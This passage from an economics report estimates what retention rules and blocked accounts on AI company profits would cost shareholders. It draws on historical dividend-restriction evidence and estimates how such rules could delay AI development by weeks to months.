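The loss can be much larger if the company has good projects and can't get external capital. Suppose it could have invested the $100 at 20% a year for ten years. With a required return of 12%, that investment would have been worth $199 today. The money in the account is worth at most $100, so the rule costs shareholders at least $99 on a profit of $100. If the company can sell new shares at a fair price, it can fund the project and avoid the loss. The cost of a blocked account to a fast-growing AI company therefore depends on how easily it can raise new money.

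The right required return for the blocked account is probably between 4% and 12%. Investors who can borrow cheaply or sell other bonds should use a rate near the bottom of that range. For those who can do neither, the 52% figure may be roughly correct.

### The chance that the money never comes out

All these figures assume that the company gets the money back. A later government might take it, the regulator might set a safety test that no company can pass, or the company might fail and leave the account to its creditors. If there is a yearly chance q that shareholders lose the money for good, the formula becomes:

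value today = ((1 + g)(1 − q) / (1 + r))^T

The table shows the value of a dollar in a blocked account that earns 4%.

| Yearly chance of losing the money | 5-year wait, 12% required | 10-year wait, 12% required | 10-year wait, 4% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.69 | $0.48 | $1.00 |
| 2% | $0.62 | $0.39 | $0.82 |
| 5% | $0.53 | $0.29 | $0.60 |
| 10% | $0.41 | $0.17 | $0.35 |

A 5% yearly chance of losing the money has the same effect as raising the required return from 12% to about 18%. The last column matters most to anyone who thinks a blocked account costs almost nothing, because at that risk even a patient investor loses 40% of the money's value over ten years. For an account in government bonds, doubts about the promise to release the money may cost shareholders more than the wait.

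Uncertainty about the release date does less harm than it may seem if the money is certain to be released. If release is equally likely after five or fifteen years, the average wait is ten years. At a required return of 12%, the dollar is then worth 51 cents, slightly more than the 48 cents for a fixed ten-year wait, because release five years early adds more value than release five years late removes. Investors may still dislike not knowing when they will have the cash.

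Microsoft once delayed paying its shareholders by choice, building up cash in case it lost its legal disputes. In July 2004, with many of them settled, it announced that it would distribute $75 billion over the next four years, according to DeAngelo and colleagues. Under a retention rule, a board that was ready to pay might still have to wait for a regulator.

### Selling shares before the release date

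A retention rule stops the company from paying its shareholders, but it needn't stop them from selling their shares to other people. Finance writers call the cash from such a sale a homemade dividend. A shareholder who wants $1 million can sell $1 million worth of shares, even if the company can't pay a dividend for ten years.

An investor can't avoid the cost of the delay by selling her shares. Suppose the company's only asset is a blocked account holding $100 that will pay out $148 in ten years. A buyer who requires a 12% annual return will pay only $48. The seller gets her cash now but loses $52. The buyer earns his 12% by waiting the ten years. DeAngelo and Karpoff make the general point that if a company will distribute less than full value, its share price reflects this, and shareholders can't recover the difference by selling their shares or borrowing against them.

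Most of the cost therefore falls on the people who own shares when investors first learn of the rule. If investors think the rule has a 30% chance of passing, the share price should fall by about 30% of the full loss before any vote. Anyone who buys later pays a price that already accounts for the delay. In a young AI company, the owners who bear the cost include founders and employees paid in shares.

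New investors can protect themselves in the same way. Suppose a company is worth $40 billion before it raises $10 billion from new investors, who get 20% of the shares. If a retention rule cuts the company's initial value to $30 billion, they ask for 25%, and the existing owners end up with 75% instead of 80%.

Shareholders in an unlisted company may have to accept even less than the formula suggests if they find few buyers or need the company's permission to sell.

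### The decision to fund a company today

A retention rule can affect an AI company years before it makes any profit, because investors fund it today in the hope of receiving profits later. The percentage loss from a given delay is the same however far off those profits are. At a required return of 12%, a dollar that the company could distribute ten years from now is worth 32 cents today. If a blocked account then holds that dollar for another ten years, it is worth only 15 cents today, again 52% less.

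The probability of large profits matters less than their share of the company's present value. Suppose the rule applies only to enormous profits, which would be worth $100 billion today if they were certain. Company A has a 1% chance of making them and a 90% chance of making ordinary profits worth $10 billion today. Company B has a 10% chance of making the enormous profits and otherwise earns nothing. Both companies are worth $10 billion, but the enormous profits account for a tenth of A's value and all of B's.

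A rule that costs as much as a 52% tax reduces A's value to about $9.5 billion and B's to about $4.8 billion. If each company needs $9 billion from investors to get started, investors will still fund A but not B. The rule raises the chance of success B needs to be worth funding from 9% to about 19%.

O'Keefe and colleagues defend the Windfall Clause by arguing that unlikely profits barely affect present decisions. This is true for Company A but not for Company B, even though B's enormous profits are also unlikely. An AI company that investors fund mainly because it might transform the economy is probably closer to B.

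The result also depends on the required return for the account. At 6%, the rule reduces B's value only to about $8.3 billion, which is still too little to attract the $9 billion. At 4%, if release is certain, B loses no value and gets its funding.

### Comparison with the Windfall Clause

At a required return of 12%, a ten-year blocked account costs shareholders about as much as a 50% donation. The Clause's rates apply to profit before tax, so the table starts from $100 of pre-tax profit and uses a tax rate of 25%.

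| Arrangement | Present value left for shareholders |
|---|---|
| No rule | $75.00 |
| 50% donation, no tax deduction | $25.00 |
| 50% donation, deductible up to the 10% limit | $27.50 |
| 50% donation, fully deductible | $37.50 |
| Ten-year blocked account, 12% required | $35.70 |
| Ten-year blocked account, 10% required | $42.80 |
| Ten-year blocked account, 6% required | $62.00 |

The 10% row uses the rate O'Keefe and colleagues chose to estimate the cost of signing the Clause. At that rate, the blocked account leaves shareholders better off than the 50% donation, no matter how the donation is taxed.

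The Clause's 50% rate would apply only to profits larger than any company will probably ever make. The rate in the next band down is 20%. If investors require a 12% return and the donation is fully deductible, donating 20% of profits costs them as much as holding those profits in a blocked account for about three years. Donating 1% costs as much as holding them for about seven weeks. For any company likely to exist, a ten-year blocked account on profits above $10 billion, the threshold in the specimen rule, could therefore be a much heavier burden than the Clause.

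The donation gives charities $50, but a blocked account that pays market interest gives the public no money, even when shareholders value the delay as a 52% loss. If the government held the money for ten years and paid no interest, it would save about 32 cents on each dollar compared with borrowing at 4%, while shareholders who require a 12% return would lose 68 cents.

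## What past limits on paying out profits did to investment

A retention rule raises investment only if the company spends the money on something it would otherwise have gone without. It could instead leave the money in the bank, repay loans, or pay for a data centre it would have built anyway with borrowed money. Nobody has tried such a rule on AI companies, but economists have studied what happened when governments and regulators asked banks to stop paying dividends, changed the tax on dividends, and taxed retained profits.

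The better studies compare companies affected by a change in payout rules with similar companies that weren't. Comparing investment only before and after the change can mislead, because something else usually changed too. For example, lending by euro-area banks jumped in spring 2020, when companies drew on their credit lines and governments began to guarantee loans.

### Euro-area banks in 2020

On 27 March 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the large banks it supervises to pay no dividends until at least October, so that they could absorb losses from the pandemic and keep lending. In July it extended the request to January 2021. The request had no legal force, but the banks followed it. *Supervisory policy stimulus* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) uses a confidential ECB survey of 110 banks. Of the 75 that had planned a dividend for 2020, 53 paid nothing. Most of the others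 had already paid or were legally committed to paying. In total the banks kept €11.8 billion they had planned to distribute.

Dautović and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from several banks at once, to separate the banks' willingness to lend from the firms' wish to borrow. Suppose a manufacturer has loans from Bank A, which cancelled its dividend, and Bank B, which never planned one. The manufacturer needs the same amount of money whichever bank it asks, so if its loans from A grow faster than its loans from B in the same quarter, the cause is probably something about the banks. The researchers used more than six million such observations from 99 banks to estimate how lending growth varied with the size of the cancelled dividend, controlling for loan guarantees, repayment holidays and cheap central bank funding.

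They measured each cancelled dividend against the bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, with riskier ones counting for more). If a bank kept a dividend worth 1% of these assets, its lending grew by 4.3 to 4.4 percentage points more than other banks' lending did. The average bank in the affected group kept 0.47%, which implies about 2.1 points of extra lending growth.

The average hides large differences:

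- Banks in the quarter closest to their regulatory capital limits didn't lend measurably more. They probably used the money to rebuild their capital.
- For loans without a government guarantee, the estimate falls from over 4 points to between 1.5 and 1.9. Much of the extra lending therefore went where the government carried the risk.
- Firms that borrowed from only one bank, most of them very small, saw no significant benefit.
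- The effect was concentrated in the third quarter of 2020, after the ECB had extended its request, and was gone by the fourth. Dautović and colleagues suggest that banks held back at first because they might have been free to pay the dividend in October.

The comparison is imperfect because banks that plan dividends tend to be healthier than banks that don't, and because lending by the two groups didn't move exactly in parallel before the pandemic. But the estimate barely changes when Dautović and colleagues drop the banks that had planned no dividend.

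Martínez-Miera and Vegas (2021) found a much larger effect among Spanish banks in *Impact of the dividend distribution restriction on the flow of credit*. Their study used the fact that some banks had approved their dividends just before the ECB's request and could still pay them. Between January and September 2020, the banks that limited their dividends extended 12% to 23% more credit to businesses than the banks that didn't. Dautović and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too high because they don't separate the effect of the dividend request from that of the emergency policies that began at the same time, so the euro-area figure is safer to use.

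Even that figure doesn't apply directly to AI companies, because banks must fund a minimum share of their assets with shareholders' money. Dautović and colleagues calculate that the €11.8 billion could have supported up to €141 billion of new assets, or about €12 for every euro kept. An AI company has no such requirement, so a retained dollar buys it one dollar's worth of chips, plus whatever lenders will add because the company has more of its own money at stake.

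The timing result is easier to apply to AI companies. The banks put the money to use once they knew they couldn't distribute it soon. An AI company that expects a retention rule to end within months would have a similar reason to hold the cash, while a five-year holding period would give it a strong reason to look for a use for it.

### How bank investors reacted

The ECB's request lowered bank share prices by around 7% in the two weeks after it was announced, according to *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank market values* (Andreeva, Bochmann and Schneider, 2023). A short delay can't explain a fall that large. Suppose a share costs €100 and the bank was about to pay a €6 dividend. If the bank pays a year late and earns nothing on the money in the meantime, an investor who requires a 12% return loses 64 cents in present value. Even if the bank had lost the €6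 altogether, the share price should have fallen by only 6%.

Andreeva and colleagues attribute part of the fall to uncertainty about future dividends, which made investors demand a higher return for holding bank shares. A small increase could have been enough. If investors expect the €6 dividend to grow by 6% a year, an increase in the return they require from 12% to 12.45% lowers the value of the share from €100 to €93.

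Andreeva, Bochmann and colleagues found in a related article, *Evaluating the impact of dividend restrictions on euro area bank valuations*, that the fall was steepest at banks that paid dividends but earned less than their investors required. The formula predicts this, because shareholders lose most from a delay when the retained money earns too little.

Mutual funds, especially those that pay high dividends themselves, also cut their holdings in the affected banks and didn't rebuild them after the restriction ended, according to *Bank Dividend Restrictions and Banks' Institutional Investors* (2025). AI companies have few investors of that kind, but some of their investors would worry that a second restriction would follow the first. Any rise in the return investors require would quickly affect a company that sells new shares every year or two. The ECB's summary of the share price study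 recommends telling investors credibly how long such limits will last, how often they will come and how severe they will be. A retention rule with a fixed end date would tell investors how long the limit will last, but not how often such limits will come.

### Sweden's investment funds

From 1955 Swedish companies could put part of their profits into an investment fund, and the government decided when they could use the money. The scheme is the nearest peacetime example of a blocked account with a release condition. Between the mid-1950s and the early 1970s, the government used it to move construction into recessions (Taylor 1982, *The Swedish Investment Funds System as a Stabilization Policy Rule*).

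A company could deduct up to 40% of its pre-tax profit by allocating that amount to its fund. It then had to deposit 46% of the allocation at the central bank (40% before 1961), where it earned no interest. The company could spend the rest as it liked. With corporate tax at about 52%, the figures for a company with a profit of 100 were:

| | No allocation | Full allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before tax | 100 | 100 |
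| Tax | 52 | 31.2 |
| Deposit at the central bank | 0 | 18.4 |
| Cash left to use now | 48 | 50.4 |

Taking part was voluntary, and a company that did was slightly better off (by 2.4) even if it never got its deposit back, because the deposit came out of money it would otherwise have paid in tax. The blocked account in the specimen rule would instead take deposits out of money that a company could otherwise spend.

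In a recession the government released the deposits to companies that invested. A company could withdraw up to 46% of the cost of a new building, tax-free, and deduct another 10% of the cost from its taxable profit. In exchange it gave up the usual depreciation allowances on the building. At a 6% interest rate, Taylor puts the net saving at 29.5% of the cost for buildings and 9.5% for machinery. The saving on machinery was smaller because the allowances companies gave up were more generous.

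A discount this large gives companies a strong reason to change when they build. In Taylor's model, a company weighs the cost of building now against the cost of building a year later:

cost of building a year early = c₁ − b(1 − h)c₂

Here c₁ is the price of the building this year, c₂ is the price the company expects next year, b is the value today of a krona received next year, and h is the fraction of the building that wears out in a year. The company builds early if it expects to gain more than this amount from having the building sooner.

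Taylor's figures imply that a building with a list price of 100 kronor costs 78.5 after normal tax allowances and 49 during a release. At these prices, with 6% interest and 2.6% wear a year, the formula puts the cost of building a year early at 6.4 kronor if the company expects no release. If it expects a release next year, the cost rises to 33.5, so nearly every company will wait. If a release is under way and will end within the year, the cost is minus 23.1, so the company saves money by building early even if it has no use for the building yet.

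Taylor points out that the releases could therefore make recessions worse if companies saw them coming, because companies would stop building just as the economy began to weaken. The scheme could help, Taylor adds, only because companies couldn't predict the dates exactly. They did get some warning of the 1962 release. Early that year the Labour Market Board, the agency in charge, told companies to expect a release soon, and it announced the release on 11 May. Companies had to start their projects before November, and the subsidy covered only work done between 1 July 1962 and 30 April 1963.

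Taylor cites a survey by Gunnar Eliasson which found that the 1962–63 release affected construction five times as much as equipment, as the difference in discounts would suggest. The survey also gave some evidence that companies switched to projects they could finish quickly. In Taylor's model, the releases change the timing of investment but not its average level over a business cycle. By 1975 the government was releasing money every year, and the scheme had become a permanent subsidy. Politicians had come to care more about long-run investment than about recessions, and officials could make the change without a new formula because they had always had some discretion over releases.

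The first lesson for AI is that if a regulator gave companies their money back only when they bought chips, they would put off purchases before the release period and rush to buy during it. The specimen rule returns the money whatever the company does with it, so it creates no discount on chips and gives companies much less reason to wait. Purchases could still surge at companies that had been short of cash.

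Drafters could also use the Swedish discount to encourage safety research, by releasing part of a company's blocked account only as a fixed share of its spending on that research. This would make the research cheaper without a separate subsidy. As under restricted reinvestment, the rule would have to count only research that the company hadn't already planned.

### Taxing dividends more heavily than retained profits

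Since 2000 Estonia has taxed profits only when companies distribute them, so companies can still choose whether to pay them out. Masso, Meriküll and Vahter, in *Gross profit taxation versus distributed profit taxation and firm performance*, compared Estonian companies before and after the reform with companies in Latvia and Lithuania.

The reform makes retention attractive because the company has more to invest and shareholders end up with more if they wait. Suppose a company has a profit of €100, the tax rate is 20% and its investments return 10% a year. Under an ordinary profit tax, it invests €80 at 8% after tax, and ten years later its shareholders receive €173. Under the Estonian tax, it invests the full €100, or 25% more, at 10%, which grows to €259 over the same period. The company then pays €52 in tax, and shareholders receive €207, or 20% more.

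Estonian companies seem to have responded partly by investing and partly by saving. *Shift from gross profit taxation to distributed profit taxation*, which makes the same comparison between the three Baltic countries, reports results consistent with companies borrowing less and holding more liquid assets (cash and anything quickly turned into cash) after the reform. It also found that the reform was associated with higher investment and productivity later. Anything else that changed in Estonia but not in its neighbours around 2000 could have contributed to these results.

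Companies can use retained profits to reduce borrowing without investing more. If a company uses €100 of retained profit in place of a €100 loan, it has reinvested the profit but built nothing extra. Having less debt makes it safer and lets it borrow again later, but an official who measured extra investment by counting retained profits would overstate it.

The Estonian result is also weak evidence for free reinvestment, because the reform let companies keep money they would otherwise have paid in tax. A retention rule increases a company's funds only by the amount it would otherwise have distributed. A fast-growing AI company that pays no dividends would have gained from the Estonian reform once it made a taxable profit, but would gain nothing from a retention rule.

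### The American dividend tax cut of 2003

In 2003 the United States cut the tax that shareholders pay on dividends, which made dividends more attractive. The cut should have raised investment if high dividend taxes had been holding it back, or lowered investment if companies invest whatever they can't profitably pay out. Yagan (2015), in *Capital Tax Reform and the Real Economy*, found neither effect.

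Investment rose after 2003, but the Roosevelt Institute's *The 2003 Dividend Tax Cut Did Nothing to Help the Real Economy* points out that it would probably have risen anyway because the economy was recovering from a recession. Yagan therefore compared C-corporations, whose shareholders pay dividend tax, with S-corporations, whose owners pay income tax on the company's profits directly, so the cut didn't apply to them. Using tax returns from 1996 to 2008, Yagan estimated that the cut had no effect on investment or employees' pay.

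These zero estimates are precise enough to rule out all but a small effect. An earlier version of *Capital tax reform and the real economy* gives an upper limit of 0.08 for the elasticity of investment with respect to the share of a dividend that a top-rate shareholder keeps. A tax cut that raises that share from 70% to 85%, an increase of about a fifth, would therefore raise investment by at most 1.7%.

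One explanation is that a permanent tax on dividends takes the same proportion whether the company pays now or later. Suppose a company has $100 and can earn 10% by investing it for a year. With a 30% dividend tax, shareholders get $70 now or $77 next year. With a 15% tax, they get $85 now or $93.50 next year. Waiting earns them 10% in both cases, so the tax doesn't affect their choice. The tax should matter more to a company that raises the money by selling new shares. An investor who puts in $100 and receives a $10 dividend each year keeps $7 under the first tax and $8.50 under the second. If many American companies had depended on new shares to fund investment, Yagan should have seen investment rise.

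This reasoning doesn't apply to a temporary limit. Dautović and colleagues compare the ECB's request to a temporary 100% tax on dividends. Under such a tax, shareholders get nothing if the company pays this year and $77 if it invests the money and pays next year, so even a poor investment is better for them than a dividend now. Yagan's result therefore doesn't prove that a retention rule would leave investment unchanged. It is better evidence against the idea that AI companies would invest less simply because shareholders found dividends more attractive.

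Dautović and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Boissel and Matray, which found that French companies invested more after France tripled its tax on dividends, because the tax left them with extra cash. This result is hard to reconcile with the American findings if dividend taxes affect all companies in the same way. It is easier to reconcile if some of the French companies had been paying dividends while leaving good projects unfunded.

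### The American tax on retained profits, 1936 to 1937

In 1936 the U.S. government taxed the profits that companies kept, the opposite of what a retention rule would do. The tax was a useful experiment because companies had to pay to keep profits, so each company's response showed how much it wanted to keep them.

Suppose the tax takes 20 cents for each dollar a company keeps. The company could avoid the tax by distributing the dollar and raising a new one from lenders or new shareholders. If it pays the tax instead, raising a dollar of outside capital probably costs it more than 20 cents, leaving aside shareholders' tax on dividends. Calomiris and Hubbard (1995), in *Tax Policy, Internal Finance, and Investment*, therefore used the tax rate on the last dollar each company kept to measure how expensive outside capital was for it.

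They then tested whether each company's investment rose and fell with its cash flow when its opportunities stayed the same, and found that it did only at companies that paid a high rate. Companies with easy access to external capital could fund the projects they wanted from whichever source was cheapest, while the rest could build only what their own profits would pay for.

This case is the most informative of these about a blocked account because it shows which companies invest less when they have less cash. A $10 billion deposit may not reduce investment at all at a company that can easily sell shares, but it could reduce investment by up to $10 billion at one that can't. The companies of 1936 were very different from AI developers, but the reasoning depends on access to capital, which investors and regulators can observe fairly well today.

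Share prices suggest that some companies kept their profits because managers wanted to, against shareholders' wishes. Christie and Nanda (1994), in *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax*, found that share prices rose when the tax was announced, particularly at companies that paid low dividends, although a new tax on companies would be expected to lower them. They concluded that managers and shareholders wanted different things. Shareholders apparently expected managers to use retained profits poorly and were willing to accept a tax to get those profits paid out.

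The two explanations can both be true, since a manager who wants to build an empire will pay a high tax to keep the money and will spend more when there is more of it. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to shareholders, because it determines whether the investment pays off, but it matters less for predicting how much a company will spend.

*Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions* (Hubbard and Reiss, 1989) found that managers also avoided the tax by manipulating expenses and delaying the recognition of revenue, which made profits look smaller. Hubbard and Reiss took this as a sign that managers valued internal money highly. They also warned that any rule about spare cash has to get managers to reveal how much they can spare. A retention rule doesn't have to force money out of a company, but a blocked account has the same problem, because the company would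 rather keep control of the cash. If managers understated profits in the same way, the deposits would be smaller than the regulator expected, and so would any fall in investment.

### Companies that received unexpected cash

Most of these studies examine policy changes that also affected other companies and the wider economy. In *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) looked for cases where a company received money and nothing else changed, and found eleven companies that had won or settled a lawsuit. The cash gave these companies no new customers or products, so they had no better projects to invest in than before.

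If a company can always raise money for a good project, extra cash shouldn't affect its investment. It could already fund everything worth doing, so it should give the windfall to its shareholders. The eleven companies didn't behave this way. *What do Firms do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard and Lopez-de-Silanes, 1993), the working-paper version, also considers whether managers were acting in shareholders' interests while knowing more than outsiders about the company's prospects, and concludes that the results have to be stretched considerably to fit this explanation. The results fit better with managers who want the company to survive and stay independent, and who want to stay in charge of it.

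Eleven companies are too few to show how common this is. The comparison with AI also depends on where the profits come from. Large profits from AI will usually mean that customers want more of it, which gives the company good reason to build more, whereas money from a lawsuit is not evidence of demand. The eleven companies are a better guide to an AI developer that earns large profits from an established product after progress has slowed or competitors have caught up. Such a company would normally start paying dividends, but a retention rule would leave the money with its managers.

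### When retained money becomes investment

Free reinvestment raises investment only at a company that would otherwise have paid out money, and such a company has often run out of good projects. The money is then likely to go to savings, loan repayments or projects that shareholders wouldn't have chosen.

The euro-area banks were an exception. They had planned dividends before the pandemic, and then their business customers suddenly needed credit. Dautović and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that banks are often reluctant to cut dividends in a crisis because a cut looks like weakness. The ECB's request let all of them cut at once. Even so, the banks with capital to spare lent more, while the weakest kept the money as protection. A shortage of cash can therefore lead a company to save its retained profits if survival is more urgent than growth.

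The table applies this to four invented companies, each with an after-tax profit of $100 billion. Under free reinvestment, a company can't make any distributions. Under the blocked account, half of the profit goes into the account and the company is free to use the rest.

| Company | Invests without a rule | Change under free reinvestment | Change under a blocked account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has $150 billion of good projects and raises external capital easily | $150 billion | None | None |
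| B has the same projects but can't raise external capital | $100 billion | None | −$50 billion |
| C has $60 billion of good projects, pays out the rest and can't raise external capital | $60 billion | Between 0 and +$40 billion, on weaker projects | −$10 billion |
| D has $150 billion of good projects, can't raise external capital and pays a $20 billion dividend out of habit | $80 billion | +$20 billion | −$30 billion if it drops the dividend, −$50 billion if it keeps it |

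Company B resembles the companies that in 1936 paid a high rate of tax to keep their profits. C is like the companies with lawsuit windfalls, and D is like a bank in early 2020 that still intended to pay its dividend. A growing AI developer that pays no dividends is somewhere between A and B. A rule that let it reinvest freely would leave its spending unchanged, whether it was more like A or B. A blocked account could reduce its spending by anything from nothing to the whole deposit, depending on how much of the blocked money investors were willing to replace.

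Investors' willingness to fund a developer can change quickly. A developer that raises tens of billions of dollars in a good year is close to A. If investors lose confidence the next year, it becomes B, and deposits that had reduced its investment by almost nothing now come out of its budget for chips and research. A blocked account would therefore cut investment most in years when external capital was scarce, unless the rule let firms withdraw earlier deposits at such times, as the Swedish government did in recessions.

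## Estimating the effect on the pace of AI development

In late 2026 the leading AI developers were distributing very little money to shareholders and raising a great deal from investors, so a rule that let them reinvest retained profits freely would have made almost no difference to them. Requiring them to hold profits in a blocked account could have slowed them, but probably only by weeks or months.

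### What AI companies do with their cash

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both made a profit in the third quarter of 2026 but had negative free cash flow, because their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses brought in.

| Quarter to September 2026, $ billion | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Profit after tax | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Capital spending | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 |
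| Dividends | about 2.7 | 1.4 |

The second column comes from Meta (2026), and Alphabet's profit, spending and cash flow come from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Alphabet's dividend total is an estimate based on the $0.22 a share given in RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026) and the company's roughly 12.3 billion shares. If both companies had put their dividends into data centres, Alphabet's capital spending would have risen by about 5% and Meta's by 4%.

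Alphabet was taking in far more from investors than it paid them in dividends. It borrowed $28.7 billion during the quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares (Asianet Newsable, *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours*, 2026). It planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year and expected significantly more in 2027 (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, 2026). Meta hoped to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

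Microsoft has long paid a quarterly dividend and bought back shares, so a rule could stop its distributions too. Amazon has never paid a dividend.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes no payouts that a reinvestment requirement could stop. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) puts its operating loss at $8.06 billion in 2025. The loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026, with a small operating profit in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Mowshowitz (2026) predicts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that "There Will Be No Dividends". Outside shareholders couldn't easily force Anthropic to pay them, because a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors (Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration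 Statement*, 2026).

Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its November listing, for a total of about $94 billion, nearly all of it new money for the company. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) estimated its cash at about $230 billion and reported that this was probably its last share sale for the foreseeable future. Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity, about $70 billion of it due within a year, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026).

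Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) reported that OpenAI had put off its own listing and was seeking $30 billion from private investors. Mint describes OpenAI's losses as deepening, and a company losing money has no profit to retain.

A blocked account could affect more companies than a ban on distributions, but accounting profit is a poor guide to which companies have spare cash. According to ABC Color, Alphabet made a profit of $200.9 billion on revenue of $357.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its free cash flow was negative in two of the three quarters. Much of the profit was probably a paper gain on its shares in other companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion. Anews attributes $94.3 billion of this to financing agreements, mainly notes convertible into shares, which rose in value as the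 company did. The same rise in Anthropic's value may therefore have counted as a profit at Alphabet and a loss at Anthropic.

If the specimen rule, which takes half of any profit above $10 billion, had applied to those nine months alone, Alphabet would have owed about $95 billion, nearly half of its planned capital spending for the year. The rule's three-year average would spread this out, but it would also let Anthropic earn about $134 billion over the next two years before it owed anything. A drafter who wants the rule to reach the newer developers should exclude such changes in value from the profit base.

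### How a rule changes capability spending

A retention rule can change how much of its own money a company has to spend on capabilities. It can also make external capital harder to raise, because investors get their returns later. And it can reduce the reward for winning, because profits are worth less to owners who can't withdraw them for years.

| | Free reinvestment | Restricted reinvestment | Blocked account |
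|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own money for capability spending | More if it would have made distributions, otherwise no change | Less, unless it would have distributed the money or spent it on permitted uses | Less, unless it would have distributed or saved the money |
| External capital | No change or less | Less | Less |
| Prize for winning | No change or slightly smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
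| Likely effect on pace | Faster at companies that make distributions, unchanged or slightly slower at others | Slower or no change | Slower or no change |

Free reinvestment can speed up development because the company must find another use for money it would have given to shareholders. Suppose a mature AI company has an annual after-tax profit of $500 billion, spends $300 billion of it on capabilities and distributes the rest. If a rule stopped the distributions, capability spending could rise by up to two-thirds. The company might instead save the money or repay loans, as some companies did after past limits on payouts. But managers who want the most capable models could spend the extra $200 billion a year on them, and shareholders could not withdraw it.

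Free reinvestment could slightly slow development at a company that makes no distributions, because investors may still worry that they will have to wait for their returns once the company matures.

A smaller prize can reduce spending even when money is easy to raise. Suppose an extra $10 billion of capability spending would improve a company's chance of winning a $200 billion prize by six percentage points. The better chance is worth $12 billion, so the company spends the money. Now suppose the prize must sit for ten years in a blocked account that earns 4%. If investors require a 12% return, the better chance is worth only about $5.7 billion, and the company doesn't spend the money. If investors accept 4% and trust the release date, the better chance is still worth $12 billion. A smaller prize could also change how careful companies are about safety, which matters when they decide whether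 to sign an agreement.

A blocked account takes no money from Anthropic or OpenAI until they make large profits. Before then, it could slow them only by discouraging investors or reducing the rewards the companies expect from success.

### From locked money to lost time

The fall in capability spending depends on how much money the rule locks up and how much of it the company can replace. The formula is new and comes from no published source:

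fall in capability spending = s(1 − f)

Here s is the amount of locked-up money that the company would otherwise have spent on capabilities, and f is the share of s that it replaces with external capital. f can also include the share replaced with cash the company already has, since this has the same effect.

Suppose a company would have spent 150, the rule locks up 40, and investors replace 30. Then f is 75%, and spending falls by 10, from 150 to 140, or about 7%.

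To turn the cut into a delay, suppose that capability spending grows by 77% a year, which is about how fast Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to increase capital spending in 2026. At that rate, spending grows from 140 to 150 in a little over six weeks. The company therefore reaches each level of spending about six weeks late. The general formula is:

delay in years = −ln(1 − x) / ln(1 + growth)

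where x is the cut as a fraction of spending and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the delay for three sizes of cut.

| Cut in capability spending | Spending grows 25% a year | Spending grows 77% a year | Spending grows 150% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (from 150 to 140) | 3.7 months | 1.4 months | 0.9 months |
| 20% | 12 months | 4.7 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 37 months | 14.6 months | 9.1 months |

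The same cut in spending delays a company less when spending is growing faster. A retention rule would therefore be less effective at slowing AI development during fast growth, which is when people who want the rule for that purpose would most want a slowdown.

The share that investors replace matters just as much. If they replace only a quarter of the 40 instead of three-quarters, spending falls by 20% and the delay is nearly five months. If they replace none, spending falls by about 27% and the delay is six and a half months.

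In 2026 the replacement share was probably close to 100% at Alphabet and Anthropic. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion in one quarter by borrowing and selling shares, more than four times its cash shortfall. Anthropic could have put $10 billion a year into a blocked account for years without changing its plans. But investors were becoming warier. The Irish Times noted that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American companies, many of them in technology, had fallen 7% in six months amid doubts about AI finances.

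The delay formula can also estimate the time gained from free reinvestment. If Alphabet and Meta had put all their dividends into capability spending, they would have gained about five weeks and three and a half weeks respectively, at 77% annual growth. The mature company that raises its spending from $300 billion to $500 billion would gain more than two years if its spending had been growing 25% a year. Free reinvestment would have done little in 2026 but could speed up AI considerably once the industry starts paying out large profits. These gains are upper limits because the companies could use the money for other things.

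### What the estimate assumes

The six-week figure is based on the assumption that the whole shortfall comes out of capability spending. To keep its research going, a company could instead cut advertising, sell an unrelated business or build fewer data centres for customers.

It also assumes that capability depends on current spending, so that if a company has 7% less to spend this year, its models are six weeks behind where they would otherwise have been. But a company keeps the chips and research it paid for in earlier years. If capability depends instead on its total spending to date, the delay builds up slowly. A 50% cut would then put the company about 5 months behind after one year and 11 months behind after three, and the delay would approach 14.6 months only later.

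Better methods shorten the delay further. If researchers doubled every year what each dollar of capability spending achieves, whatever the company's budget, and spending also grew 77% a year, a 50% cut would cause a delay of 6.5 months instead of 14.6. The actual delay is probably between the two, because finding better methods also takes money.

The chip market could also weaken the effect. If every developer has 7% less to spend and the supply of chips stays the same, chip prices may fall until developers can buy as many as before. If the rule binds only one developer, its rivals can buy the chips it gives up. felipecalerof's blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that the industry is already short of computing power. In such a market, reducing developers' budgets may lower chip makers' profits more than it slows AI.

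The formula gives the delay for one company, but the pace of AI depends on whoever is ahead. If the rule delays the leader by 14 months and a rival the rule doesn't cover is 4 months behind, the most capable AI in the world arrives at most 4 months late. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On these figures, a severe rule that applied only in the United States could delay the world's most capable AI by about a year at most.

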